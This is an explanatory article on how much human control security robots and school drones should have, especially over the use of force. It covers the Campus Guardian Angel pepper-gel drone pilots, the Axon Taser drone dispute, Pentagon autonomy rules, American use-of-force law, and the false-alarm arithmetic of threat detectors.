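# Human or autonomous control of security robots in schools and public places

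## The robots in use and the decisions they involve

A security robot is a ground robot or drone that a police force, school or private guard company uses to patrol a place, watch it, respond to alarms or use force there. Most carry cameras and other sensors and have no means of deliberately hurting anyone. A small number have carried pepper spray or explosives, or can fly fast enough to injure a person they hit. An operator steers some robots continuously, while others patrol a route with nobody at the controls. The debate over human and autonomous control is about how to divide the work between people and robots, and disagreement is greatest over robots that can hurt someone.

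Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, in *Regulating Police Robots*, surveyed the field as it stood in 2023. They count as a robot any machine that takes in information, processes it and acts on the world. They also note that the same robot may have an operator steering it for one task, a supervisor watching it for another and neither for a third. The phrase "autonomous robot" is therefore not very informative unless the task is specified.

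### Patrol, emergency calls and force

Ground patrol robots require the least human involvement. Isaacs and colleagues give the example of the K5, made by the American company Knightscope, which an owner can set to patrol without human supervision. The New York police announced in 2023 that a K5 would patrol Times Square and its subway station, and schools and universities have also used patrol robots. Some of these robots read licence plates or flag predefined events, such as an open window or a person in a restricted area. Outside the United States, police in Singapore have used robots against smoking in prohibited places, and police in Tunisia used them to enforce a pandemic curfew. A road patrol robot in China detects traffic violations and identifies the drivers.

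Private security now includes drones. Asylon's *Guardian Security Drone* describes a drone that lands by itself on a base station, which swaps its battery in under three minutes. According to this vendor description, software manages the flight planning and the drone flies itself, while certified operators in a company control centre supervise the missions as they happen.

People are more involved when police send drones to emergency calls. In 2018 Chula Vista, California, began launching drones from the roof of its police headquarters in answer to 911 calls, a practice called drone as first responder. Operators in a control centre fly the drone and tell officers on the way what they see. By 2023 the programme had responded to more than 16,000 calls, according to Isaacs and colleagues. More recently, software has been given a part in the launch. Motorola Solutions' *BRINC unveils Guardian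 drone as first responder* describes a plan to connect BRINC's Guardian drone (unrelated to Asylon's Guardian) to a program that picks out phrases such as "heart attack" in a 911 call to help the dispatcher, who still decides whether to send a drone. An officer in distress can also prompt a launch with the emergency button on a radio, but the company's wording leaves it unclear whether anyone reviews that launch.

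Robots that use force on people are rare. In 2016, after negotiations broke down, Dallas police attached explosives to a bomb-disposal robot and used it to kill an active shooter. Robots of that type are largely teleoperated, meaning a person steers them continuously from a distance. Police outside the United States have used robots with pepper spray, tear gas and paintballs. American attempts to make robots that use force routine have mostly stalled. San Francisco approved a proposal to let police use such robots, then revoked it after a public backlash. Axon, which makes the Taser, paused the Taser drone it had announced in 2022. Campus Guardian Angel is the only system of this kind that has since reached American schools.

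### How Campus Guardian Angel works

Mithril Defense, a company in Austin, Texas, makes and operates the system. Justin Marston, its chief executive, and Bill King, a retired Navy SEAL, founded it in 2023, after Marston saw how well small drones worked against armed men in Ukraine. The drones wait in charging boxes inside the school, and pilots in Austin fly them. Marston has said people fly every drone, and no public account contradicts him. Those accounts are based almost entirely on the company's statements to reporters and its staged demonstrations, so they describe how the system is meant to work.

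A response begins with an alert. Teachers and other staff can raise one by pressing a panic button or through a mobile app, as The Colorado Sun (2026) explained after a demonstration at a Colorado school. DroneXL's *Mithril Defense Puts Pepper-Gel Drones in High School Hallways* (2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal investigation, adds that a camera can also raise one when its software detects a weapon. Marston likewise told DroneLife that the alert might come from a school's existing technology. The alert therefore does not always need a person, though most descriptions of the system have a teacher pressing a button.

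The staff in Austin then try to find out whether the alert is a false alarm. Khristof Oborski, the company's director of tactical operations, told The Colorado Sun that they rely heavily on local police and on the school resource officer, a police officer stationed at the school. They also listen to the teacher. They treat screaming as strong evidence of a real attack, but if the talk is casual, they ask the officer to find whoever set off the alert. The company can also look through the school's cameras before it launches anything. Listening for panic seems a reasonable way to catch a button pressed by accident, but it would be much less useful for catching a sincere mistake, because a teacher who wrongly believes that a student has a gun will also sound terrified.

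According to NewsNation's *Texas startup using drones to stop active school shooters*, if the team believes the threat is real, a commander loads the school's digital map and issues a flight plan, and then the pilots launch the drones. The drones leave in waves of three from the nearest box and have 10 to 15 minutes of battery.

The pilots search the building using a three-dimensional replica that the company makes in advance with video-game software. The company overlays the feeds from the school's cameras on it, so that the team can look into the building before a drone reaches the right corridor. Blad (2026), in *Drones to Stop School Shootings*, notes that the drones cannot get through closed doors unless someone opens them, and that their lances break windows only where the glass has no ballistic film. She also quotes a school safety consultant, Michael Dorn, who warns that several teachers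 often press their buttons at once, and that an attacker may have moved to another part of the building before anyone works out where he is.

Accounts differ slightly on how the drone is used once it finds the attacker. According to The Washington Times (2025), the pilot first orders the attacker through a loudspeaker to drop the gun. If he does not comply, the pilot uses sirens, then pepper balls, then flash-bang devices, and finally rams him with the drone. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Georgia high schools to test 'less-lethal' drones to confront active shooters* gives a shorter sequence of noise, pepper spray and ramming. Recent descriptions usually mention strobe lights and pepper gel and leave out the flash-bangs. The drone, which weighs 2.5 pounds according to The Colorado Sun, rams the attacker at about 60 miles per hour. Marston expected the impact to cause extreme pain but said, "You probably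 don't die". These measures all count as less-lethal force, which is not meant to kill but can still injure or kill.

It is not clear how binding the sequence is. The Colorado Sun describes the command centre as deciding second by second whether to fly, switch on the lights and alarm, release the gel or ram, which sounds more like a set of options than steps the pilot must take in order. The company's account of who must authorise force has also changed since 2025. Marston told DroneLife that the drones keep confronting the attacker until he surrenders or shuts himself in somewhere they cannot reach, in which case they guard the area.

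Flying is only part of the work in the control room. Government Technology's *Texas Startup Proposes New Defense Against School Shooters* gives a team of 11, four of them pilots. Straight Arrow's *Company wants to deploy drones to stop school shootings* lists the other jobs:

- a threat tracker, who finds the armed person and follows their movements;
- a camera watcher, who picks the best views from the school's cameras and shares them with the team and the police;
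- a tactical commander, usually someone who has done hostage rescue in the special forces or a police SWAT team;
- four liaisons, who talk to officers on site, to teachers and to the people who reported the threat.

Adding the four pilots makes 11, so the two accounts are consistent. One of the pilots also has to find the school resource officer and talk to police as they arrive. Other reports differ slightly. The Washington Times counted 12 people, Blad counted five pilots, and The Colorado Sun mentions a paramedic who can advise teachers on treating the injured. The drones fly in waves of three, so four or five pilots are enough for each drone to have its own, and more people assess the situation than fly the drones.

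The company planned four such rooms so it could handle four emergencies at once. King told Government Technology that he could find no sign in the data that Texas had ever come close to needing that many.

### The state pilots

Florida was the first state to pay for the system. In June 2025 Governor Ron DeSantis approved $557,000 for three school districts, and the money went to Deltona High School in Volusia County, Boyd H. Anderson High School in Broward County and Godby High School in Leon County. In March 2026 all three schools were expected to go live at the end of that month, according to The Texas Tribune's *Photos* (2026), but the schedule slipped. At the start of May the drones at Deltona were still being demonstrated on a plastic dummy, and Marston was promising live service in August, according to Central Florida Public Media's *Drones vs. active shooter* (2026).

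Deltona began using the system in the autumn of 2026. It has 13 boxes of three drones each, in places such as the cafeteria, the gym and the auditorium. A company representative said in Tampa Bay 28's *Thousands of Florida students head back to school with drones on campus* that the first deployment was never meant to protect the entire school. Florida has since added money for three more districts but had not named them by August.

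The status of the other two Florida schools is less clear. Police1's *Could drones stop a school shooter?*, published in October 2026, reports a USA Today finding that the system was not yet operational at five or more of the participating schools in Florida and Georgia. A spokesperson for the Broward district said that it had not evaluated, endorsed or authorised any specific drone capability, including pepper spray. This is odd for a district in the middle of a pilot, and it suggests that a school may have drones in the building without permission to use them on people.

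Georgia's plan began in February 2026 as a $500,000 pilot at four schools and grew to about $550,000 and five schools. Forsyth Central High School, one of the five, opted out, and in May the other four (Gainesville, River Ridge, Coffee County and Statesboro) were still deciding whether to take part, as WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta school backs out of pilot program to test drones* reported. Troup County High School, which was not on the original list, has since joined. In late September an official there expected 24 drones within three to four weeks. The pilot runs to the end of the school year, after which the legislature will decide whether to extend it.

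In Colorado, one charter school, John Adams Academy in Sterling Ranch, is paying for the drones itself. It held a demonstration on August 5, 2026 and was due to open on August 24 with the drones as part of its safety plan, but the coverage does not confirm that the system has started operating there. Louisiana is further behind; Blad reported in May that lawmakers were close to approving a similar measure, and Police1's October account of where the system is spreading does not include the state.

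Deltona is therefore the only school where the reporting clearly shows that the drones are operational. Marston acknowledged in October that nobody had used them in an actual school shooting.

In November 2025, however, The Washington Times reported that the company was running a pilot with 500 drones at dozens of schools in Colorado, Florida, Texas and the District of Columbia. That is hard to reconcile with Police1 and The Spokesman-Review's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters*, which both call Deltona the first installation.

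The later account is correct. The Washington Times article identifies only five schools hosting tests in 2025, four in Texas and one in the District of Columbia, and its Colorado example is a demonstration at a private school. One of the Texas districts was Boerne, near San Antonio, whose security chief told DroneLife (2025) in April that everything his officers had done with the company so far was about getting live images and reports from the operations centre. The Texas Tribune found in March 2026 that Boerne was still testing without a contract, that the company had given 25 demonstrations around the country, and that the Florida systems were still being installed. The company withheld the names of most participating schools for security reasons, so there may have been a few more trials. But the evidence for 2025 supports at most trials and demonstrations, and the figure of 500 drones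 at dozens of schools should not count as a record of deployment.

The price has also changed. Schools that lease the equipment pay about 50 cents per square foot a year, and schools that buy it pay about 25 cents for operations. The company puts the total at roughly $8 per student per month. Marston had earlier quoted Government Technology $4, plus $15,000 for a box of six drones. Marguerite Roza, an education finance professor, estimated for The Washington Times that the system cost about $20 per student per year, compared with $220 for a full-time security officer. At $8 a month, the system costs $96 a year, nearly five times her estimate and a bit under half the cost of the officer. The higher price is also more consistent with Florida's grant. Split evenly, the grant gives each school about $186,000, and a year at Deltona, which has some 1,700 students, would cost about $163,000.

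### The question in dispute

At Deltona, people make nearly all the decisions, but other machines already do some of the same work without them. A K5 can patrol alone, and a camera can raise the alert. Someone might let software search a corridor but insist that a person decide whether to spray someone in it. Someone else might want a person to confirm the alert, since every later step depends on it, and care less about who flies the drone. A third person might object to the spraying and ramming no matter who decides. Which of these steps must a person decide: the alert, the check, the launch, the search, the warning, the gel or the ramming?

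## Degrees of human control

Four terms are commonly used to describe how much control a person has over a robot. In teleoperation, a person steers the robot continuously from a distance. With a human in the loop, the robot cannot take a given action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the robot acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the robot acts by itself and nobody can intervene in time.

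Whether a guard is on the loop or out of it depends on whether they can intervene in time. A guard who needs five seconds to stop a patrol robot is on the loop for its route, but out of the loop for a collision that is over in half a second.

The loop terms are used mostly in discussions of weapons, and Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* notes that they are not agreed legal categories. Teleoperation refers to steering, while the three loop terms refer to decision-making.

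Isaacs and colleagues describe some levels between full human control and full autonomy. In assisted teleoperation, a person steers but the robot may help, for example by avoiding a collision on its own. Under supervisory control, the operator sends the robot somewhere, monitors its progress and can override it. Under executive control, the operator only sets a high-level goal, such as patrolling a car park, and the robot works out how to do it, with or without someone watching.

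### Dividing the work by function

A security robot's work has up to six parts: detecting a possible problem, launching, navigating, identifying who or what the threat is, warning people and using force. The table shows who does each part for the K5, Chula Vista's drones, Campus Guardian Angel and an imagined drone that does everything itself.

| Function | Patrol robot | First-responder drone | School drone | Hypothetical fully autonomous drone |
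|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Software flags set events, such as a person in a restricted area | A caller rings 911 | A teacher presses a button, or camera software detects a weapon | Software |
| Launching | The owner sets up the patrol, which the robot then runs | Police staff | A commander, after the team checks the alert | Software |
| Navigating | The robot | An operator | A pilot | Software |
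| Identifying | Software reads licence plates on some models; people assess the rest | The operator and officers, from the video | A threat tracker and the pilots | Software, by matching people to a description |
| Warning | Varies; some robots have speakers | Mostly officers on the ground | A pilot, by loudspeaker | Software |
| Using force | None | None | A pilot | Software, on an instruction given in advance |

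The word "autonomous" is a poor guide to how dangerous a robot is. The patrol robot is the most autonomous of the three real systems, but it has no weapon. The school drone is the only one built to hurt anyone, and people run almost every part of its work. "Human-piloted" can also mislead, because it applies to the school drone even when a camera raised the alert that sent the pilots looking for a gunman.

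Military labels have a similar problem. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update*, Tan (2026) points out that the Pentagon classes some weapons as semi-autonomous purely as a matter of policy, although they can run fully autonomously. The label describes how the operators have agreed to use the weapon, and they could change that agreement without changing the hardware.

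### Axon's Taser drone

The most detailed attempt to specify which decisions a person must make came from a dispute over one product. In 2021 Axon told its AI Ethics Board, an outside advisory panel, that it was planning ION, a Taser module that police could mount on a drone or robot and fire remotely. Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues (2023) describe what followed in *Axon's Project ION*. They are nine former board members and staff of the Policing Project, a New York University group that works on police accountability, so this is largely one side's account.

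The board considered only the use its members found most persuasive. A Taser reaches 25 feet at most, and officers usually need to be closer than that to hit reliably, so they may use a gun instead against an armed person. A Taser on a drone could get close without putting an officer at risk, and the person might survive.

The board deliberated for about a year. It first wrote the safeguards it would want in a pilot programme, then in May 2022 voted eight to four against going ahead with the pilot. The vote assumed that Axon would adopt every safeguard, so the two sides did not disagree about whether a person should control the weapon. The four in favour thought the safeguards reduced the harms enough to justify a trial in a few cities, given that American police shoot and kill more than a thousand people each year. The eight against doubted that police agencies would follow the safeguards.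 The United States has some 18,000 agencies of very uneven quality, and many do not rigorously enforce their existing policies. Some members also feared that remote weapons would lead police to use force more often.

Less than three weeks later, on June 2, Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings. A gunman had killed 21 people at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas, the week before. Axon's executives described drones that might be stored in school ceilings until a remote operator flew them, with help from the school's cameras. The board had discussed schools only briefly and never evaluated using the drones there.

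Nine of the twelve members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned on June 6. Eight had voted against the pilot, so at least one member who had been willing to support it also left. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they objected to the constant surveillance the plan would involve and to Axon's failure to consult them as promised. They also thought the drones had no realistic chance of stopping mass shootings. Their later report gives practical reasons, among them that a drone cannot get through a closed door, which Axon then suggested solving by cutting openings in the doors, and that attackers often wear body armour.

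Axon paused the project but did not abandon the idea. The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* found that in 2023 the company still described less-lethal robots as an early concept. Axon had shipped no Taser drones by then. Campus Guardian Angel later brought much the same arrangement to schools, without the Taser.

### The safeguards

The board's report sets out these conditions on who may decide to fire:

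- **A person decides each use.** The board ruled out autonomous weapons. A human operator must make every decision to use force, case by case.
- **No standing instructions.** An operator may not order the drone in advance to fire on, for example, every suspect holding a gun.
- **A firing lock-out.** For the pilot programme, the officer could not fire until a supervisor had confirmed that doing so complied with the applicable policies. If the policy allowed the Taser only against armed people, the supervisor might first have to confirm that the suspect was armed.
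- **An operator on the scene.** Officers must be on the scene when they operate the drone. Before the Taser fires, they must also have a line of sight to both the drone and the suspect, unless that would endanger officer safety.

The safety exception waives only the line-of-sight requirement, so an officer may take cover behind a wall but may not work from another city. The board was less strict about software that does not make the decision. It would have let an AI system help aim the Taser, for example, if the system first passed a public, independent audit for bias.

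The rule against standing instructions is the most divisive. A standing instruction is an order given in advance to use force on anyone who meets a description. A person makes that decision, but without knowing who will fit the description. "Anyone holding a gun" covers the attacker, but also a plain-clothes officer and a student who has just picked the gun up off the floor. If a person decides case by case, someone at least looks at that student before the weapon fires.

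The board wrote little about the work that comes before any use of force. The Policing Project's *Police Robots*, a template for regulating police ground robots and drones, covers it in more detail. Under the navigation rule in the Policing Project's *Accountability*, human operators should decide where a robot goes and how it interacts with people, and the system should record their commands automatically. Software may suggest where to send the robot if a person makes the decision, and the robot may avoid obstacles by itself. The drafters acknowledge that courts have probably not yet defined precisely how much control this requires.

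Under their stricter rule on speech, only a person may hold a two-way conversation through a police robot, and that person must begin by giving their name and agency. General announcements in an emergency are exempt.

Barry Friedman founded the Policing Project and chaired Axon's board, so the agreement between the two groups' rules should not count as independent support. The groups differ most on force. The board at least designed a pilot, while the Policing Project's *Force* calls for a moratorium on police use of force by robot, whether or not a person is in control.

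### Control by instructions given in advance

Others think that a robot carrying out a standing instruction is already under human control. Bill Edwards, a retired soldier who now works on defences against drones, calls mature AI systems "bounded executors of human intent" in Small Wars Journal's *Disciplined Autonomy* (2026). A War on the Rocks article on myths about autonomous weapons similarly argues that people exercise judgment when they authorise force, before anyone deploys the weapon. It adds that talk of loops wrongly suggests continuous oversight, which even conventional weapons lack.

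One argument is that controlling a machine means deciding what it may do, and that a person can do this beforehand by limiting where the machine acts, for how long, against what and how far it may escalate. On this view, if the machine stays within those limits, everything it does carries out that person's decision, and the person remains accountable for it.

Plenty of ordinary safety equipment works this way. Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, compared drones in schools to sprinklers, which people accept without wanting someone to approve each use. But heat is a fairly good sign of fire, and a sprinkler that goes off by mistake does not usually hurt anyone. Holding a gun is a less reliable sign that someone is an attacker, and a drone's mistake could shock the wrong child. The argument seems right for a patrol route, where the owner can set precise limits and an error does little harm.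 It is much weaker for force, because the person writing the instruction cannot foresee everyone who will match it.

Edwards thinks AI is only beginning to mature and that people must keep the authority to escalate. He expects that by 2035 people will set the intent and constraints but no longer approve every action. The board's rule has no end date, so it would still require a person to decide even if software became better than people at telling attackers from bystanders. In that case, Edwards would presumably let the software act within limits.

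### Meaningful human control and the Pentagon's wording

The term "meaningful human control" comes from debates about military weapons. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) lists it among the ways to reduce the ethical and legal risks of military AI. The term has no settled definition. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude someone who presses a button without understanding what will happen. On most readings, the person needs enough information to judge the particular case, enough time to use that information and a real ability to refuse.

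Meaningful control depends on more than whether a person is in or on the loop. A supervisor who has a clear view of one slow robot and can stop it at any moment is only on the loop. That supervisor may still have more meaningful control than an operator in the loop who has to approve a request every few seconds from a blurred picture.

The US Department of Defense uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise that judgment. The directive categorizes weapons mainly by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets (Congressional Research Service, 2026). It covers the department's own weapons, including non-lethal ones, but not unarmed platforms, and it does not bind police forces or schools.

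The directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon. Most such weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and approval at the same level again before fielding. Exemptions include supervised systems that defend bases by intercepting attacks.

The word "appropriate" in the Pentagon's directive lets a person make the judgment in advance. According to War on the Rocks, a commander might satisfy the directive by authorising a weapon to attack a certain kind of target in a set area for a set time, even if nobody reviews each individual target. The same arrangement would break the Axon board's rule against standing instructions.

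The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. In a letter to the Secretary of Defense, Senator Gallego (2026) dated the order to June 5, which put the deadline at September 3. He asked how the department would reduce the risks if a revision limited operators' ability to use their own judgment. It is unconfirmed whether the department has issued an update, and the latest version available to check is from January 2023. Meanwhile, the Senate Armed Services Committee has endorsed a draft defence bill that would put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

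Other Pentagon documents suggest a move from humans in the loop to humans on the loop. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes targeting doctrine that the military revised in April 2026. The doctrine contrasts current systems, in which a person initiates actions, with future ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Asked about this, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements could both be true, since the official was describing current practice and the doctrine's statement concerns future systems.

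### Hard cases

Suppose a drone flies itself to an armed student and a pilot triggers the pepper gel. A human is in the loop for force and at most on the loop for navigation. The International Committee of the Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention, so this drone does not qualify. It would also meet the Axon board's rule that a person decides each use. But this assumes that the pilot or a teammate chose the student. If software made that choice, the pilot would be deciding whether to use force on someone the software had already identified.

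Ramming makes it harder to separate flight from force, because the drone is the weapon and the last second of flight is the use of force. An autonomous drone could fly most of the way to the attacker and hold its position, but a person would have to approve the final run to keep a human in the loop.

Suppose a pilot marks an attacker on the screen, the radio link drops, and the drone keeps following him. This could easily happen, since signals between an operator and a robot can degrade, and the ACLU, an American civil liberties group, adds that someone could hack them. If the drone only films him, it is navigating with a human out of the loop, which could help officers on their way. If it can also spray him, whether a human controls the use of force depends on whose test applies. The pilot chose a particular man, so this is not quite a standing instruction, but it still fails the board's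 broader requirement that a person make each decision to use force. The man may have dropped the gun since the link failed, or the drone may have lost him in a crowd and locked on to someone else.

Directive 3000.09 is more permissive here. A weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other limits its operators intended, and if it cannot, it must stop or get further input from them. With the link down, it cannot get that input, so it could carry on only until it could no longer stay within those limits. For a school, the board's answer seems better, and the drone should do no more than follow. War on the Rocks gives unreliable communications as a reason for building autonomous weapons, but that argument concerns a war in the Pacific, whereas at a school police officers would be on their way to take over.

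A person who approves a choice made by software is formally in the loop, even with only two seconds to decide. Rick Smith imagined a similar case in his 2019 book *The End of Killing*, as The Markup recounts. An algorithm detects gunfire in a daycare centre and drops a drone from its mount, another algorithm locates the muzzle flash, and police fire the Taser remotely, all within two seconds of the gunfire. In what is left of those two seconds, the officer could perhaps notice an obvious mistake, but could hardly find out whether the person near the flash was the attacker or an officer shooting back. A supervisor would have no time to release a lock-out. The officer therefore has little meaningful control, whatever experiments show about how often quick approvals catch errors.

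What the drone does when the officer fails to respond also matters. If the drone needs approval to fire, it will not shock anyone while the officer is distracted. If it fires unless someone vetoes the shock, the officer is only on the loop, and the drone will fire if he is distracted.

An evacuation siren that sounds automatically when a camera detects a gun would not break the Policing Project's rule on speech, which covers only two-way conversation. The project's navigation rule might still apply if a drone picked out one student and sounded the siren at him, because under that rule people should decide how a robot interacts with people. Isaacs and colleagues describe a drone accessory, sold by a company that Axon bought, that fires five bursts at 165 decibels, compared with about 140 for a handgun. Noise that loud can injure someone's hearing, so a person should decide whether to use it,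 as with any other use of force.

Deltona High School's system is close to the last case. A pilot in Texas flies a drone in Florida and decides on each use of force, but sees the attacker only through cameras. This is teleoperation with a human in the loop and no standing instruction. It does not meet the board's conditions. The danger of standing in view of an armed attacker would probably excuse the pilot from needing a line of sight, but nothing excuses the pilot from being on the scene. The tactical commander could act as the supervisor, although orders are a weaker control than a lock that physically stops the pilot from firing.

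The board wanted officers on the scene because they would be aware of what was happening around them. The company's camera feeds, building replica and liaisons may give the pilot some of that awareness. The board did not consider whether these would be enough, because it wrote its conditions for police officers using Tasers and never wrote any for schools.

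## Judging who is a threat and how much force is justified

The main argument for having a person decide when a robot uses force has four premises:

1. Force is justified only if it is necessary and proportionate on the facts of the moment.
2. Judging that means reading a person's intentions and the context.
3. Software cannot yet do this reliably.
4. A person can, even from a distance.

The argument applies only to force, so it is not a reason to have a person steer a patrol robot around a car park. It also depends heavily on its last premise. If a pilot in another city judges no better than the software does, the other three premises count against using robots to apply force at all.

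### The American standard for police force

One night in October 1974, Memphis police officer Elton Hymon went behind a house where a neighbour had reported a break-in and saw someone run across the yard. He saw no weapon by torchlight and was reasonably sure the suspect was unarmed. When the suspect began to climb a fence, Hymon shot him in the back of the head. The suspect, Edward Garner, was 15 and was carrying a purse and ten dollars from the house.

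A Tennessee statute allowed officers to use "all the necessary means" to arrest a suspect who fled after a warning. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the state could not use this statute to justify deadly force against an unarmed suspect who posed no danger. An officer may use deadly force against an escaping suspect only if nothing less will stop them and the officer has good reason (probable cause) to believe there is a significant risk that the suspect will kill or seriously injure someone.

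The Tennessee statute worked much like a standing instruction. It authorized force against anyone who met a description that included people like Garner. The ruling only partly supports the first premise, because the court replaced a broad rule with a narrower one, and someone could write a narrower instruction for a robot too.

Four years later, in *Graham v. Connor*, the court set the general test for force during a stop or arrest, which is that it must be objectively reasonable to a reasonable officer on the scene, given what the officer knew at the time. Courts consider the severity of the crime, the threat the person posed and what the officer did to control the situation, such as giving a warning. They ignore the officer's motives and try not to judge with hindsight, so a decision can be reasonable even if it turns out to be wrong. *Policing Police Robots*, an American law review article,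 points out that courts also make allowance for officers who have to decide in a split second.

This is a weaker requirement than the first premise. The United Nations' Basic Principles on police force, adopted in 1990, are closer to that premise. Under them, officers should try non-violent means first and keep any force in proportion to the offence and the aim. In *Will #BlackLivesMatter to Robocop?*, a preliminary draft about automating police force, Asaro (2016) argues that American federal, state and local standards all fall short of the international ones, and that a robot built to follow the American standards would be dangerous. The first premise is therefore a moral claim stricter than American constitutional law. An officer or a machine could pass the legal test and still use force that turned out to be unnecessary.

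Judging force "on the facts of the moment" also requires considering what led up to that moment. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), officer Roberto Felix had stopped Ashtian Barnes's car near Houston over unpaid tolls. When Barnes started to drive away, Felix jumped onto the doorsill, and two seconds later he fired into the car and killed him. The lower courts considered only those two seconds, in which an officer clinging to a moving car could reasonably fear for his life. All nine justices held that courts must also consider earlier events, which can make an ambiguous movement look more or less threatening. They sent the case back without deciding whether the shooting was reasonable.

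A detector that finds a gun in a single video frame has even less information than the lower courts considered. But a pilot who first sees a student when the drone comes round the corner may not know much more, unless a colleague has explained what happened before. The justices also did not decide whether an officer's own role in creating the danger counts against him. That question could matter a good deal for drones, since someone might raise a weapon only because a drone is flying at them.

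The ACLU says the constitutional test for using force is generally the same whatever the weapon, including a remotely controlled robot. The test covers police and other public officials, so it may not apply directly to a private company's pilots.

### Reading intent and context

Almost any object can be used as a weapon, though most rarely are. Asaro argues that a robot would therefore have to recognise a hammer, crutch, cane or oxygen tank as a weapon only when someone was using it as one. It would also need to know local customs and laws, since Sikhs in India carry religious knives and many Americans may carry guns openly. Even an object that looks like a gun may be a toy, and American police have shot people holding toy guns in playgrounds and in the toy section of a Wal-Mart.

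Movements are no easier to interpret. At the trial of the Los Angeles officers who beat Rodney King, experts went through the video frame by frame and interpreted a movement of his ankle as a sign that he meant to get up and fight. Asaro argues that it could just as well have been a normal reaction to a blow. The robot's designer has to choose which interpretation to build in. Failure to obey doesn't reliably show that someone is a threat either. Asaro mentions a case in which police shot a deaf man who had not followed their spoken orders, and a person in a mental health crisis may also be unable to follow orders. The robot would also have to notice when someone surrenders, and stop, even though some people will fake it.

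Proportionality also requires a value judgment, because the harm done by even the least force that would work must be weighed against the harm it prevents. Shooting someone to prevent a punch would usually be wrong even if nothing else could prevent it. Asaro thinks this judgment is harder for police than for soldiers, because police have to give weight to the rights of the person they are using force on, while an army may treat killing an enemy as an objective.

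In some cases, intent doesn't have to be worked out. If a man is firing into a classroom, force against him is plainly justified. The judgment is harder before he has fired, after he has dropped the gun, or when an officer starts shooting back. Software that could act only against someone who was shooting would avoid much of the problem of intent, but it would have to wait until he had fired, and by then he might have killed someone.

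Asaro also argues that statistics about how people tend to behave cannot show what one particular person is about to do. This is true, but human officers also generalise from other cases, for example when they see a hand go into a pocket and expect a gun. An officer, however, can ask a question, wait or move, and then change his mind. A robot could be given some of these abilities, so the argument is strongest against software that makes a single quick classification and acts on it.

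### What software can recognise

The term "threat detection" often covers three tasks, each harder than the one before: finding an object that looks like a gun, telling whether it is a real gun, and judging whether the person holding it is about to hurt someone. A system's success at the first task is weak evidence that it can do the other two.

Asaro expected software to get steadily better at predicting physical events, such as where a blow will land, but thought that reading intentions was nearly impossible for any technology then foreseeable. He argued this from the nature of the task and did not test any system. He was writing in 2016, and vision-language models, which answer questions about images in ordinary language, can now describe what people in a scene appear to be doing. His prediction is therefore a poor guide to what software can do in 2026. But plausible descriptions do not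 show how often a model is wrong, and a model that describes most scenes well could still mistake a drama student with a prop rifle for an attacker.

Vendors' figures do not settle this either. A claim that a detector is "99% accurate" could mean that it found 99% of the guns in a set of clear pictures chosen by the company, which leaves out how often it mistakes an umbrella for a gun. A company can also raise the share of guns its detector finds by making it more sensitive, but this also causes more false alarms. A useful independent test would report both missed guns and false alarms, on footage the vendor had never seen, with the lighting, distances and crowding of a real school. It would include phones, tools and toy guns, since detectors in real schools have mistaken harmless objects for weapons.

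Testing whether software can judge intent would be harder. Real attackers are so rare that researchers would mostly have to use actors, who know they are meant to look threatening and may make the task too easy. The researchers would also need scenes in which someone puts a gun down or turns out to be a police officer, to see whether the software changes its answer.

The claim that software cannot judge threats reliably is plausible, but it rests mainly on argument rather than measurements. This may not matter much for deciding whether to arm a robot today, because anyone who wants to let software use force on students should have to show that it works. A lack of good measurements is a reason to refuse.

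### How rare attackers affect the error rate

Even a very accurate detector would mostly flag innocent people if attackers were rare enough. The hypothetical numbers below illustrate this.

Suppose a school network receives 1,001 alerts, one of which involves a real attacker. If a detector correctly flags 99% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it will flag an average of 0.99 attackers and 10 innocent people. The chance that a flagged person is an attacker is therefore 0.99 divided by 10.99, or about 9%.

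In general, the number of innocent people flagged per attacker flagged is

innocent cases per attacker × (false-alarm rate ÷ detection rate).

The table changes one input at a time.

| Innocent cases per attacker | Attackers flagged | Innocent cases flagged | Innocent people flagged per attacker flagged | Chance that a flagged person is an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 1% | 10.1 | 9% |
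| 1,000 | 90% | 1% | 11.1 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 5% | 50.5 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.1% | 1.0 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.01% | 0.1 | 91% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% | 1.0 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 1% | 101 | 1% |

The false-alarm rate and the rarity of attackers affect the ratio far more than the detection rate, which is the figure a company is most likely to advertise. Missing ten times as many attackers only raises the ratio from 10.1 to 11.1, though those misses matter a great deal to the people the attackers shoot.

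The result also depends on whom the detector judges and how often. In the example, the detector runs after an alert. If it instead judged every student at a school of 1,700 once a day, with the same 1% false-alarm rate, it would raise about 3,060 false alarms over a 180-day school year. At almost every school, none of the students flagged would be an attacker.

A second check can greatly reduce false alarms. If another detector with the same error rates checked everyone the first had flagged, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, about one innocent person would remain flagged for every ten attackers. But the mistakes would probably be related, because a realistic toy gun is likely to trigger both detectors. Combining different kinds of evidence, such as camera images and the sound of gunfire, should work better than running two similar programs on the same image.

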